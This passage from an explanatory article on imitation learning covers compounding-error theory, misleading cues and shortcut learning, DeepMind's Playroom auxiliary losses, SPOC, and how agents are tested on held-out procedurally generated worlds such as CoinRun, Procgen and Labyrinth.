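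Spencer and colleagues also found that plain behavioural cloning did very well on common imitation benchmarks of the time. They argue that these tasks were too easy to reveal compounding error, because the policy could represent the demonstrator's behaviour and there was enough data to learn it. Success on such a benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can recover from its mistakes in a harder setting.

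### When longer episodes do no harm

The classical bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. Foster and colleagues ask instead how well a cloned policy will perform after training on $n$ recorded episodes. They find that the length of the episodes can drop out of the answer entirely. For a demonstrator that always takes the same action in the same state, their bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

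$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total cost of an episode, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses between. If a task either succeeds or fails, $R$ is 1. With a million candidate policies and 99% confidence, about 1,530 demonstrations are enough to bring the agent's failure rate within ten percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so this example illustrates the scaling but is a poor guide to how much data a real agent needs.

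The proof considers whole episodes. Suppose the agent and the demonstrator start in the same state and meet the same chance events. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions and so reach the same states. The probability that an episode contains any disagreement is therefore the same whichever is in control, and the shift between their state distributions no longer matters. A disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most $R$, however many steps remain.

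The remaining step is to show that disagreements become rare. Minimising the logarithmic loss, which DeepMind also used, selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable. The error of this estimate over whole episodes shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, regardless of their length. The older analysis had an additional factor of $T$ because it added up a separate error for each step of the episode.

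The result has several conditions:

- The set of candidate policies must include the demonstrator's.
- The policy must share its parameters across time steps, as one network used throughout an episode does. If it had separate parameters for each step, it would have more to learn as episodes grew longer.
- The total cost must not grow with the episode's length. If it does, so that $R=T$, the loss grows linearly with $T$, which is still better than quadratically.

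Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training policies on episodes of different lengths, using a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The gap between agent and expert did not grow with episode length in either task, and it shrank slightly in the Atari game. The expert in both tasks was a trained program, which fits the theory better than a large group of human players does.

The guarantee is weaker for demonstrators who sometimes act differently in the same state, as people do. If the total penalty is bounded, the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on the episode's length, but halving the gap can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the penalty can accumulate at every step, the number needed may again grow with the square of the length.

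The Playroom doesn't fully satisfy the first condition either. Its agent has a small vocabulary, so it cannot exactly reproduce players who typed whatever they liked. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when policies cannot represent the expert, training them to predict the next action can, in the worst case, multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with episode length. The paper also suggests that any efficient change to the training method is unlikely to do much better.

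Mistakes in the recordings cause a different problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the demonstrator takes a random wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and require the agent to perform as well as the demonstrator would without this noise. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. For 1% noise and episodes of 859 steps, that is a factor of about 5,600, and only about one recording in 5,600 would contain no wrong action. This does not conflict with Foster and colleagues, whose agent only has to match the behaviour in the recordings. If the agent can ask even a noisy demonstrator for advice in the states it reaches, the requirement no longer grows exponentially.

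### Continuous actions

Robots often choose quantities such as a steering angle or a joint position. In that setting the theory can be far more pessimistic. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct tasks that look easy. The demonstrator behaves smoothly and predictably, and the effect of any single disturbance dies away exponentially. Even so, if training produces a similarly simple policy, there are cases in which its error when acting is at least

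$$c\,\min\left(1.05^T\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right).$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon_n$ is, up to a constant, the error that a good method can achieve on the demonstrator's states after $n$ demonstrations. $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy can change from one state to the next, and $c$ is a constant. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The growth in error stops at the ceiling $1/ML^2$.

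Errors can grow even when disturbances die away by themselves, because the policy's own corrections can cause instability. A car that runs straight when nobody touches the wheel can still weave more and more widely if the driver overcorrects. Simchowitz and colleagues build two versions of a task, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's corrections are safe in its own version but destabilising in the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to distinguish the versions. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. Any simple policy that imitates well must therefore go badly wrong in at least one version.

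In a simulation of this construction, plain cloning eventually did worse than random actions or no action at all. More flexible policies did better, particularly when they committed to several actions at a time (action chunking). Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But if disturbances don't die away on their own, in some tasks no method can keep error from growing exponentially using ordinary demonstrations alone.

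These findings are compatible with those of Foster and colleagues because the two analyses measure error differently. An agent choosing between the "forward" and "left" keys can match a player's choice exactly, but one choosing a steering angle might turn 30.01 degrees when the demonstrator turned 30. If any difference counts as a disagreement, the steering agent disagrees at nearly every step, however well it was trained. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the typical size of the error shrinks as $1/n$ while the probability of a mismatch stays at 1. The bound for whole episodes still holds in that example, but it guarantees nothing. Rounding each angle to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible again, but it adds a rounding error that can itself grow exponentially.

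The Playroom lies between these cases because its movement keys and grab button are discrete, while the nested squares make gaze almost continuous. A small error in gaze usually matters little when the agent is crossing a room, but it can make a grasp fail.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) treat stability as the counterpart of recoverability in continuous control (*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*). In a stable system, the effect of a bounded disturbance stays bounded and fades over time. They point out that many robots have a low-level controller that aids stability by steering the arm towards the position the policy requests.

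The controller's settings also affect how likely an agent is to fail. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) derives a bound on failure that multiplies the validation loss by how much the controller amplifies errors. The bound is loosest for stiff controllers with little damping. A policy with a lower validation loss can therefore be more likely to fail than another if its controller amplifies errors more.

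*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested how many actions a robot policy should carry out before observing its surroundings again. If compounding error were the main concern, reducing it should have made frequent observation the better choice, but several interventions that reduced it changed the best number of actions only modestly. When the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current state, compounding error had a large effect only in the smallest dataset, which contained 100 demonstrations. These results suggest that the worst cases of compounding error are less common when agents have plenty of data, though the study covered a limited set of tasks.

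### Mistakes in a newly generated room

An agent makes its first mistake sooner, on average, in new rooms. Suppose its error rate is 0.001 per step in its training rooms and 0.002 in new ones. The average wait for the first error falls from 1,000 steps to 500, and the chance of completing 859 steps without an error falls from 42% to 18%. An earlier error leaves more of the episode in which the agent can move further from the states in its training data.

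The bounds can accommodate this if we treat the room as part of the starting state. Each new draw from the generator is then another possible start, and $\varepsilon$ must be the error rate on recordings from new rooms, not training rooms. DeepMind's validation recordings each come from a new room, so they provide the right kind of estimate. A thousand recordings from a single room are not a thousand independent samples of what the generator can produce, so we can't count them as such when applying the guarantee of Foster and colleagues to new rooms. Once a tester changes the generator's settings, even the validation error no longer provides the $\varepsilon$ that the bounds require.

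Recovering from mistakes is harder to learn when the data contains only one episode per room, played by one pair of players. If the solver lifted the keyboard at the first attempt, the recording doesn't show what to do after dropping it. Rooms generated after training have no recordings. The agent has to apply what players did after similar mistakes in other rooms.

Some recoveries should transfer easily between worlds. A keyboard that the agent has failed to grasp looks much the same on any table, and trying again takes the same few actions. Other recoveries depend on the layout, since a dropped duck may end up in plain view in one room and behind a bed in another. A wrong turn may take only a few steps to correct in a two-room ProcTHOR house but lead to a long search in a ten-room one. How much a mistake sets the agent back, $u$, therefore varies from one world to the next, and an agent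 can make its worst mistakes in layouts for which it has no recorded recovery.

Such failures are hard to diagnose. Gao and colleagues point out that a missed grasp may result from an outdated estimate of the object's position, an unsuitable grip or a late movement, and that the cause can't be identified from the miss alone. In a new room, the agent may also have misjudged an unfamiliar view before it moved. Whatever the cause, its next action depends on how the network responds to a history that no demonstrator produced.

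## How a trained policy chooses actions in states it has not seen

The recordings do not specify how the agent should respond to a history they do not contain, as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* acknowledges. The network treats such a history like some of the recorded ones, and the agent's next action depends on which ones.

### Which situations count as alike

A policy network turns the history of observations, $o$, into a list of numbers called its representation, $\phi(o)$, and then turns the representation into action probabilities. In the simplest design, the last step multiplies the representation by a list of weights $w_a$ to give each action $a$ a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. If $o$ is a recorded history and $o'$ is a new one, the odds of choosing action $a$ over action $b$ can change only by a limited amount:

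$$\left|\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o')}{\pi(b\mid o')}-\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi(b\mid o)}\right|\;\le\;\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o')-\phi(o)\rVert.$$

Suppose the right-hand side is 0.2 and the agent's only choice is whether to grab. A policy that grabs with probability 0.9 in the recorded situation will then grab with probability at least 0.88 in the new one. The Playroom agent has more layers between representation and action, but the same reasoning applies with a different constant.

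How close two views are in the representation need not match how similar their pixels are. A small step to the left changes thousands of pixel values but should hardly affect the action. Replacing a distant orange duck with a red one changes very few pixels, but it matters a great deal if the setter asked for the orange duck. A good representation brings the views before and after the step together and keeps the views with different ducks apart.

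Some agents choose actions by explicitly comparing their current situation with recorded ones. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) describes one such agent for Minecraft. It uses a pretrained network to represent its current situation, finds the closest situation in 100 recorded human episodes, and copies the player's actions. It searches again when the two situations become too different or after a set time. The agent found a cave in 40% of test episodes, compared with 15 to 30% for three cloned policies built on the same type of network and trained on the same recordings. But the representation was heavily biased towards visual similarity, so two forest scenes could count as close even if they required different actions.

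Copying the action from the nearest recorded state is crude when that state is very different from the current one. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, also look up the nearest recorded states, but they train a network to predict the action from those states, the actions taken there, and how the current state differs from each. The policy can then adjust a recorded action instead of repeating it.

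Ordinary networks may come to work like lookup tables without being designed to. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They used a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of movements. When they put the cup between two training positions, the robot almost exactly replayed one of its training movements instead of making a movement partway between the two recorded for those positions. It did so even when they replaced the image from one of its two cameras with a picture of a cat or a dog.

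These results come from small datasets. In a toy problem, the same researchers found that a large network memorised 20 points on a star-shaped curve but learned the whole shape when trained on 100,000. The Playroom agent was trained on over half a million episodes, so it is less likely to be literally replaying them. But policies trained on a lot of data can still depend too much on appearance. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) suggests that robot policies which seem to combine an instruction with a scene may instead be interpolating among "visually indexed motor programs".

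### Misleading cues

A network can also group situations by a feature that accompanied the right action in training but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies that receive the same images, except that the dashboard is masked for the second. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first policy learns to brake when the light is on. That rule is nearly always right in the recordings, because braking lasts for many frames. When the policy is in control, however, the light comes on only after the brake is applied, so the rule cannot make the car start braking.

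*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes an experiment that added the previous action to the screen of several Atari games as a small number. In Pong, the policy trained with this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy trained without it, but scored fewer points. The paper also cites earlier driving experiments in the game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, yet it travelled about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing on held-out recordings cannot reveal that a policy relies on such a cue, because the demonstrator is still in control and the cue still predicts the demonstrator's actions.

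The recordings show what the driver does when the light is on, $p(a \mid \text{light on})$, but a policy has to be based on what the driver would do if someone else switched the light on, $p(a \mid do(\text{light on}))$. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then look for the subset that contains only true causes of the expert's actions. With ten inputs there are 1,024 subsets. The recordings lack the information needed to choose between them, so the researchers either ask the expert what to do in states where policies using different subsets choose different actions, or run the policies and compare their rewards.

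Spencer and colleagues dispute this diagnosis and attribute the failures to covariate shift, which feedback between actions and observations makes worse. The disagreement is mostly about the remedy. On either account, a misleading cue does harm only when the agent's behaviour or a new world changes how often the cue accompanies the right action, compared with the recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews cases from driving and robotics and concludes that the problem remains unsolved. Most cases have needed their own fix, and the general remedy of asking an expert during training is expensive.

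Removing an input that a policy wrongly relies on may not solve the problem. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its previous velocity command. When the developers withheld the command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead, which carries much the same information.

The Playroom's generator rules out some misleading cues by choosing colours independently of object types, but the players' behaviour can create others. For example, an outline appears around an object within reach. Players mostly approach the object they intend to lift, so the rule "grab when an outline appears" would predict many of their grabs correctly. An agent that followed this rule would lift whatever it reached first. DeepMind did not test for this cue, though one of its cloned agents behaved similarly, as described below.

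Camera position can mislead a policy too. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many projects. When asked to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three went to pick up a drink can, a task found only in a different part of the collection.

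Their explanation starts with how such collections are put together. Suppose two equally large sets of recordings have no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, and that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each set. The viewpoint then reveals which set a recording belongs to, which is one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues measure the strength of this link by normalised mutual information, where $u$ is the task and $v$ is the viewpoint:

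$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and $C$ is the total entropy of the tasks and viewpoints within the two sets. If each set contains one task filmed from one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1, so the policy can ignore the instruction. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each set, $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals one bit, but identifying the task takes two more, which the policy has to get from another source.

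A real robot showed the same effect. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot policy, on two instructions, using recordings filmed from a different viewpoint for each. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the other instruction. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success on the swapped pairings rose to 75% and the policy stopped confusing the tasks.

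More variety can also worsen generalisation. In a simulated version, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One policy's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. A generator with a huge number of rooms would have the same weakness if, for example, it put every bed-related task in a room with blue walls. An agent trained there might later pursue the wrong goal competently, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

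The cue a policy relies on can be hard to identify even after the policy has failed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each direction usually went with a particular background colour. One diagnostic method wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, the feature the robot should have used. Another traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background, and rebalancing the data brought the success rate to 84%.

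### The Playroom's auxiliary losses

Behavioural cloning teaches the Playroom agent little about what a duck looks like, because most of the recorded actions are movements or changes of gaze. A setter typically types one instruction in roughly 2,000 steps, and even after DeepMind spread its words over successive steps, only about six steps contained a word to predict. DeepMind therefore added two auxiliary losses, training objectives that improve the agent's representation without specifying an action.

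The language-matching loss trains a classifier to tell whether an image and an instruction come from the same episode. For each of the $B$ episodes in a batch, the classifier receives the image $v_{n,t}$ at step $t$ with the correct instruction $\ell_n$, and again with the instruction from the next episode in the batch, $\ell_{n+1}$ (the last episode borrows from the first):

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{LM}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[\ln D(v_{n,t},\ell_n)+\ln\big(1-D(v_{n,t},\ell_{n+1})\big)\Big].$$

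$D$ is the estimated probability that the pair belongs together. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 adds 1.39 to the loss at each step, while one that outputs 0.9 for true pairs and 0.1 for false ones adds 0.21. A solver told to "lift a red robot" will usually end up looking at a red robot, so the classifier can do well if the representation it shares with the policy captures both redness and the shape of a robot.

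This works less well for setters, who often talk about objects across the room. DeepMind addressed this with an object-in-view loss. At each step, the network receives a colour and an object name, such as "yellow duck", and predicts whether that object is in view, which it is half the time. The simulator provides the correct answers, which are needed only during training. To do well, the network must recognise the duck from different distances and angles, and when other objects partly hide it.

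Both losses make it harder for the network to rely on accidental features of a room. They also make the network more likely to treat colours and object types as separate components. According to the theory of compositional generalisation, the ordinary training loss alone may not have this effect.

DeepMind tested the agents in rooms from held-out episodes by replaying the human setters' instructions and asking people to judge videos of the results. The agent trained by cloning alone succeeded 20.12% of the time, and adding the auxiliary losses raised this to 37.28%. An agent without vision succeeded 2.27% of the time, while human solvers exceeded 90%. The losses had an even larger effect on the instructions the agent gave as setter. The share of coloured objects it mentioned that were in the room rose from 24% to 66%, compared with 87% for people.

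A simpler experiment helps explain the gain. DeepMind trained agents on 40,498 successful human episodes in which the solver had to put a particular object on a bed. The plain cloned agent appeared to pick up objects at random and put them on the bed, so it had learned the movements but not how to choose the object. Adding the auxiliary losses improved its performance considerably.

The improvement in the main test is far larger than the uncertainty in the human ratings, which was about one percentage point, but DeepMind trained only two copies of each agent. DeepMind added both losses at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether the losses narrowed the gap between training rooms and new ones or improved performance in both.

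*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains a robot policy's representation to track the task's progress instead of the scene's appearance. In simulation, the policy's performance dropped less than that of comparable policies when the camera, lighting or background changed.

### Perception in generated houses

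*SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that perception limits imitation-trained agents. Its agent learned by imitating planning programs in about 200,000 houses generated with ProcTHOR. The planners knew where everything was and took the shortest path, while the agent had only two cameras and an instruction. The researchers tested the agent in new houses on four tasks: searching for an object, picking up an object in front of it, fetching an object, and visiting every room.

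The study compared three pretrained image encoders, the part of the network that turns a picture into a representation. A separate test gave the agent the target object's true location in the image whenever the object was visible. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| | Search | Pick up | Fetch | Visit rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | 19.6 | 64.1 | 1.8 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
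| DINOv2 encoder | 47.5 | 87.7 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 44.8 |
| SigLIP encoder | 55.0 | 90.1 | 14.0 | 40.5 | 49.9 |
| SigLIP with true detections | 85.0 | 91.2 | 47.3 | 36.7 | 65.0 |

Changing the encoder nearly doubled average success without any new demonstrations. The encoders differ in both design and training, so the comparison doesn't show which property caused the improvement.

Giving the agent true detections helped greatly when it had to find something, and hardly at all when it started in front of the object or had no target. The small drop in room visiting could easily be chance, since each task had only about 195 test episodes. When the researchers expanded the list of possible targets from 15 types to 863, success at object search was 33.7% without detections and 83.9% with them. Nearly all the difficulty added by the longer list therefore came from recognising the target.

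Even with true detections, the agent failed more than half of its fetching tasks, which also required it to control an arm, so perception was not the only obstacle. The tests also don't show whether novelty caused all the perception errors, because they all took place in new houses. The agent might make similar errors in its training houses.

An imperfect object detector can still help. In real rooms, a version of SPOC with an existing detector succeeded in 83.3% of searches, compared with 50% for the version without one. These figures come from only 88 trials across both versions and all four tasks.

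SPOC also shows that generalisation can produce useful behaviour absent from the demonstrations. The planner that produced them knew where the mug was, so it never looked into a room and turned back, but SPOC did so when the mug wasn't there. This is probably because many recorded paths began in a room without the target and led out through the door. To the agent, a room it has just searched without finding the target may look much like one of those starting points.

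### Image augmentation

Developers can also directly specify which differences a network should ignore. In image augmentation, they alter the training images, such as by cropping or recolouring them, and keep the original action as the correct answer. This teaches the network to respond to both versions the same way. Ehsani and colleagues describe augmentation as critical to SPOC's performance, both in simulation and in real rooms.

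Training a policy on altered images works only if the original action is still right for the altered image. Shifting an image, for example, moves the objects in it, so the agent may need to turn its gaze differently. DeepMind randomly cropped, rotated, shifted and sheared images in the Playroom, but only for the discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish human behaviour from the agent's. A shift makes little difference to whether behaviour looks human, and without such changes the discriminator could memorise the exact colour of a few pixels in one recording.

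More elaborate changes can break a specific misleading link. Xing and colleagues used an image-generating model to redraw each robot recording from the other camera's viewpoint. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 55%. Recording a third object from both viewpoints achieved 75%, but required new demonstrations.

Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*, tested how much small alterations to the training data help an agent generalise. They recorded 78 episodes on one map of a 3D city game, in which the player had to reach a building, open its door with a button and get inside before the door closed. Their agent received positions and labels for nearby objects instead of images, so they altered those inputs, for example by adding noise or blending consecutive states. They selected the 19 agents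 trained with augmentation that did best on the original map and tested them on four altered maps.

| Change to the map | Agents that beat the version without augmentation |
|---|---|
| Building moved slightly, 6 obstacles | 16 of 19 |
| Building moved very slightly, 17 obstacles | 5 of 19 |
| Building moved further and turned, 5 obstacles | 17 of 19 |
| Building behind the starting position, 5 obstacles | 1 of 19 |

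Among the agents that did better, average success was 20 to 80% higher in relative terms, with wide variation. Augmentation helped most when the recorded route was still roughly right. When the goal was behind the agent, it needed a route that was in neither the recordings nor the slightly altered copies of them.

### What representations cannot teach

With a better representation, the agent that missed the blue keyboard could recognise it from an odd angle. It could then respond as players did when they saw a keyboard from a similar position, perhaps by walking up and grabbing it.

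But this recovery would be a fortunate side effect. Training computes the cloning loss and both auxiliary losses only on histories that people produced, so none of them teaches the agent to choose an action because it leads back to familiar states. The agent may still do nothing after a missed grasp if the closest recordings show players who had finished. DeepMind says that its own auxiliary losses can improve responses to new inputs but cannot train a policy to seek out the states that demonstrators usually occupy.

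Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar doesn't solve the problem either. He et al. built an explicit lookup table that stops the robot when the current image is too unlike any in training. With a strict threshold, one version flagged all seven altered scenes. With a looser threshold, it flagged only two and found the correct recorded movement in the other five, so the strict threshold would have stopped the robot in several scenes it could have handled. Stopping may be the safest choice, but it leaves the task unfinished. To learn how to get back on course, an agent needs training that includes the consequences of its own actions, which DeepMind provided through adversarial imitation.

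## Testing on new worlds from the same generator

To measure how well an agent copes with new draws, researchers let it act in worlds that the training generator builds from other seeds.

### The held-out-seed protocol

Researchers start by dividing up the seeds. They might use seeds 0 to 9,999 for the training worlds and later seeds for the test worlds, leaving every other setting of the generator alone. After training, the agent acts in both sets of worlds without learning any further. The generalisation gap is its success rate in the training worlds minus its success rate in the test worlds:

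$$G = S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{test}}.$$

The agent's own mistakes affect its scores in both familiar and new worlds, so the gap between the scores mainly measures how much worse it does because the worlds are new. An agent that gets stuck after every missed grasp could fail half its tasks in both familiar and new rooms, and the gap would then be zero.

Different seeds can produce the same world if the generator can make only a small number of worlds. For example, a maze of 3 by 3 tiles has only 192 layouts in which exactly one route joins any two tiles. If researchers drew 32 training mazes and 32 test mazes from these at random, about five of the test mazes would also be in the training set. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) separates its grid worlds by seed, which works only because each seed gives a different world.

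Comparing the worlds themselves is safer. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, do this for their maze benchmark, Labyrinth. They compute a hash, a short identifying code, from each maze's structure and use it to keep repeats out of all the sets. This catches only exact copies. As they point out, two small mazes can have different walls but the same route from start to goal, so an agent can solve a new test maze by repeating a route from training.

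Researchers also tend to train several versions of an agent and keep the best one, which can inflate its score. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 50%, and researchers test each in its own 100 worlds. The highest score will average about 59% by luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a version by its score in a separate validation set of worlds, then running only that version in the test worlds. The agent itself acts in these worlds, unlike in DeepMind's validation episodes.

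### CoinRun and Procgen

In reinforcement learning, this protocol goes back largely to two game benchmarks, CoinRun and Procgen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the end of the level. The game's developers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. The game has $2^{32}$ seeds, so a random test level had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one of those two million. They repeated the experiment five times with new training levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with the better of two networks.

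| Training levels | Success in training levels | Success in new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the network and the game. With a smaller network, the gap was still 12 points after training on 4,000 levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only its surroundings and had to remember the rest, even the better network had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes. That gap closed between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes.

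An agent can score equally well on training levels and new levels and still have more to learn. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, agents trained on 25,600 levels scored 12.2 on both, while agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored about 15.9 on both.

Procgen extended the approach to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that the agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. Repeating that experiment for every new method would take too much computation, so they recommended training on 500 levels, or 200 at the easy setting. They chose 500 because it is near the point where agents begin to generalise, so a large gap on Procgen partly reflects a deliberately small training set. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that training on 200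 Procgen levels gave limited generalisation and that the gap narrowed with 1,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also warn that some games had small gaps only because the agents did badly on both training and new levels. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same point to comparisons of methods, where a small gap is not enough to show that a method is good.

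Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, applied the protocol to behavioural cloning. They recorded people solving 200 levels of two Procgen games, 20 times each. In one, the player looks for cheese in a maze, and in the other, heist, the player collects keys to reach a gem. The cloned policy approached the maximum score in its training levels, but its score in new levels fell slightly as training continued. In a version with 100 mazes, the policy still overfitted after the researchers more than doubled the number of recordings of those mazes.

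Their theory helps explain why. Part of their bound on the policy's error shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recordings per world. Another part shrinks only as $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of different worlds and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour relied on information about the particular world. Recording more demonstrations in the same mazes does not reduce the second part.

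Zisselman and colleagues reduced $I$ by showing human players only their immediate surroundings, which forced them to explore. The policy still trained on images of the whole maze. It did about as well as the ordinary policy in training levels and better in new ones.

### Labyrinth

Gavenski and Rodrigues presented Labyrinth, a benchmark specifically for imitation learning, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Each world is a two-dimensional maze that the agent sees in full from above. In the main test, the maze has 5 by 5 tiles, with the start in the lower left corner and the goal in the upper right. The agent moves one tile at a time and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. A solver finds every route to the goal, which gives testers a list of the correct actions on every tile, something nobody could draw up for the Playroom. Testers can therefore tell exactly where an agent goes wrong.

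Gavenski and Rodrigues built 100 mazes each for training, validation and testing. They recorded shortest routes through the training mazes and used them to train agents with six methods:

- **BC** is plain behavioural cloning.
- **DAgger** also consults the solver during training.
- **GAIL** trains the agent against a discriminator.
- **BCO** and **IUPE** learn from recorded observations without the actions.
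- **SQIL** turns imitation into a reinforcement-learning problem.

Any practice during training took place only in the training mazes. The table shows the percentage of mazes that each agent solved.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| BCO | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 |

All six agents failed in nearly every test maze. The ranking on the test set means little, because IUPE's five successes in 100 mazes are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 11%. IUPE's drop from 21% in validation to 5% in testing is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows why a good validation score can't replace a final test.

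Some of these agents had not learned their training mazes, so the results are less discouraging than they look. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained the BC agent for ten times as long, it solved every training maze and 34% of the test mazes. With a larger image encoder, BC again solved every training maze, and 53% of the test mazes. The original agent was the worst of the three but had the smallest gap between training and test success, at 35 percentage points, compared with 66 after longer training and 47 with the larger encoder.

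Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that the improved agents learned better visual features but still did not learn to navigate. The evidence for this is weak, because a hundred mazes is a very small training set by the standards of CoinRun, and solving 53% of new mazes could mean that the agent has partly learned to navigate. Training on thousands of mazes would help settle the question.

In mazes of 4 by 4 tiles, BC showed no gap between training mazes (34% solved) and test mazes (37%), perhaps because small mazes share so many routes. In the 5 by 5 mazes, changing only the starting tile did not hurt performance, with BC solving 40% and IUPE 80%. New wall layouts were therefore much harder for these agents than new starting positions. When the researchers also moved the goal, which took the test outside the range of the training data, all six agents scored zero.

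Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth partly because common imitation benchmarks hardly test generalisation. In MountainCar, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They recorded one expert episode, which scored −106.45, and replayed its exact actions in 100 new episodes without using the car's state. The replays averaged −104.87, better than the −110 needed to count as solved. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, they repeatedly copied the expert's action from the closest recorded state. This scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

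These shortcuts work because new episodes start in almost the same state as the recorded ones, and in Hopper because small errors in the actions do little harm. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an agent can deal with a new world.

### Random play and the choice of action

A success rate in new worlds also needs a baseline, because pressing buttons at random succeeds fairly often in some games. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this random baseline in eight Procgen games. The agents learned 2D games by reinforcement learning, so their scores don't carry over to imitation in 3D worlds. But the problems come from how researchers run the test, and they can test cloned agents the same way.

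Keshari trained six agents per game on 200 levels and tested them on 100 others. Each agent played both by sampling actions according to its policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The random baseline chose among all 15 actions with equal probability in the same levels. The table gives average scores in new levels for five of the games.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable actions |
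|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

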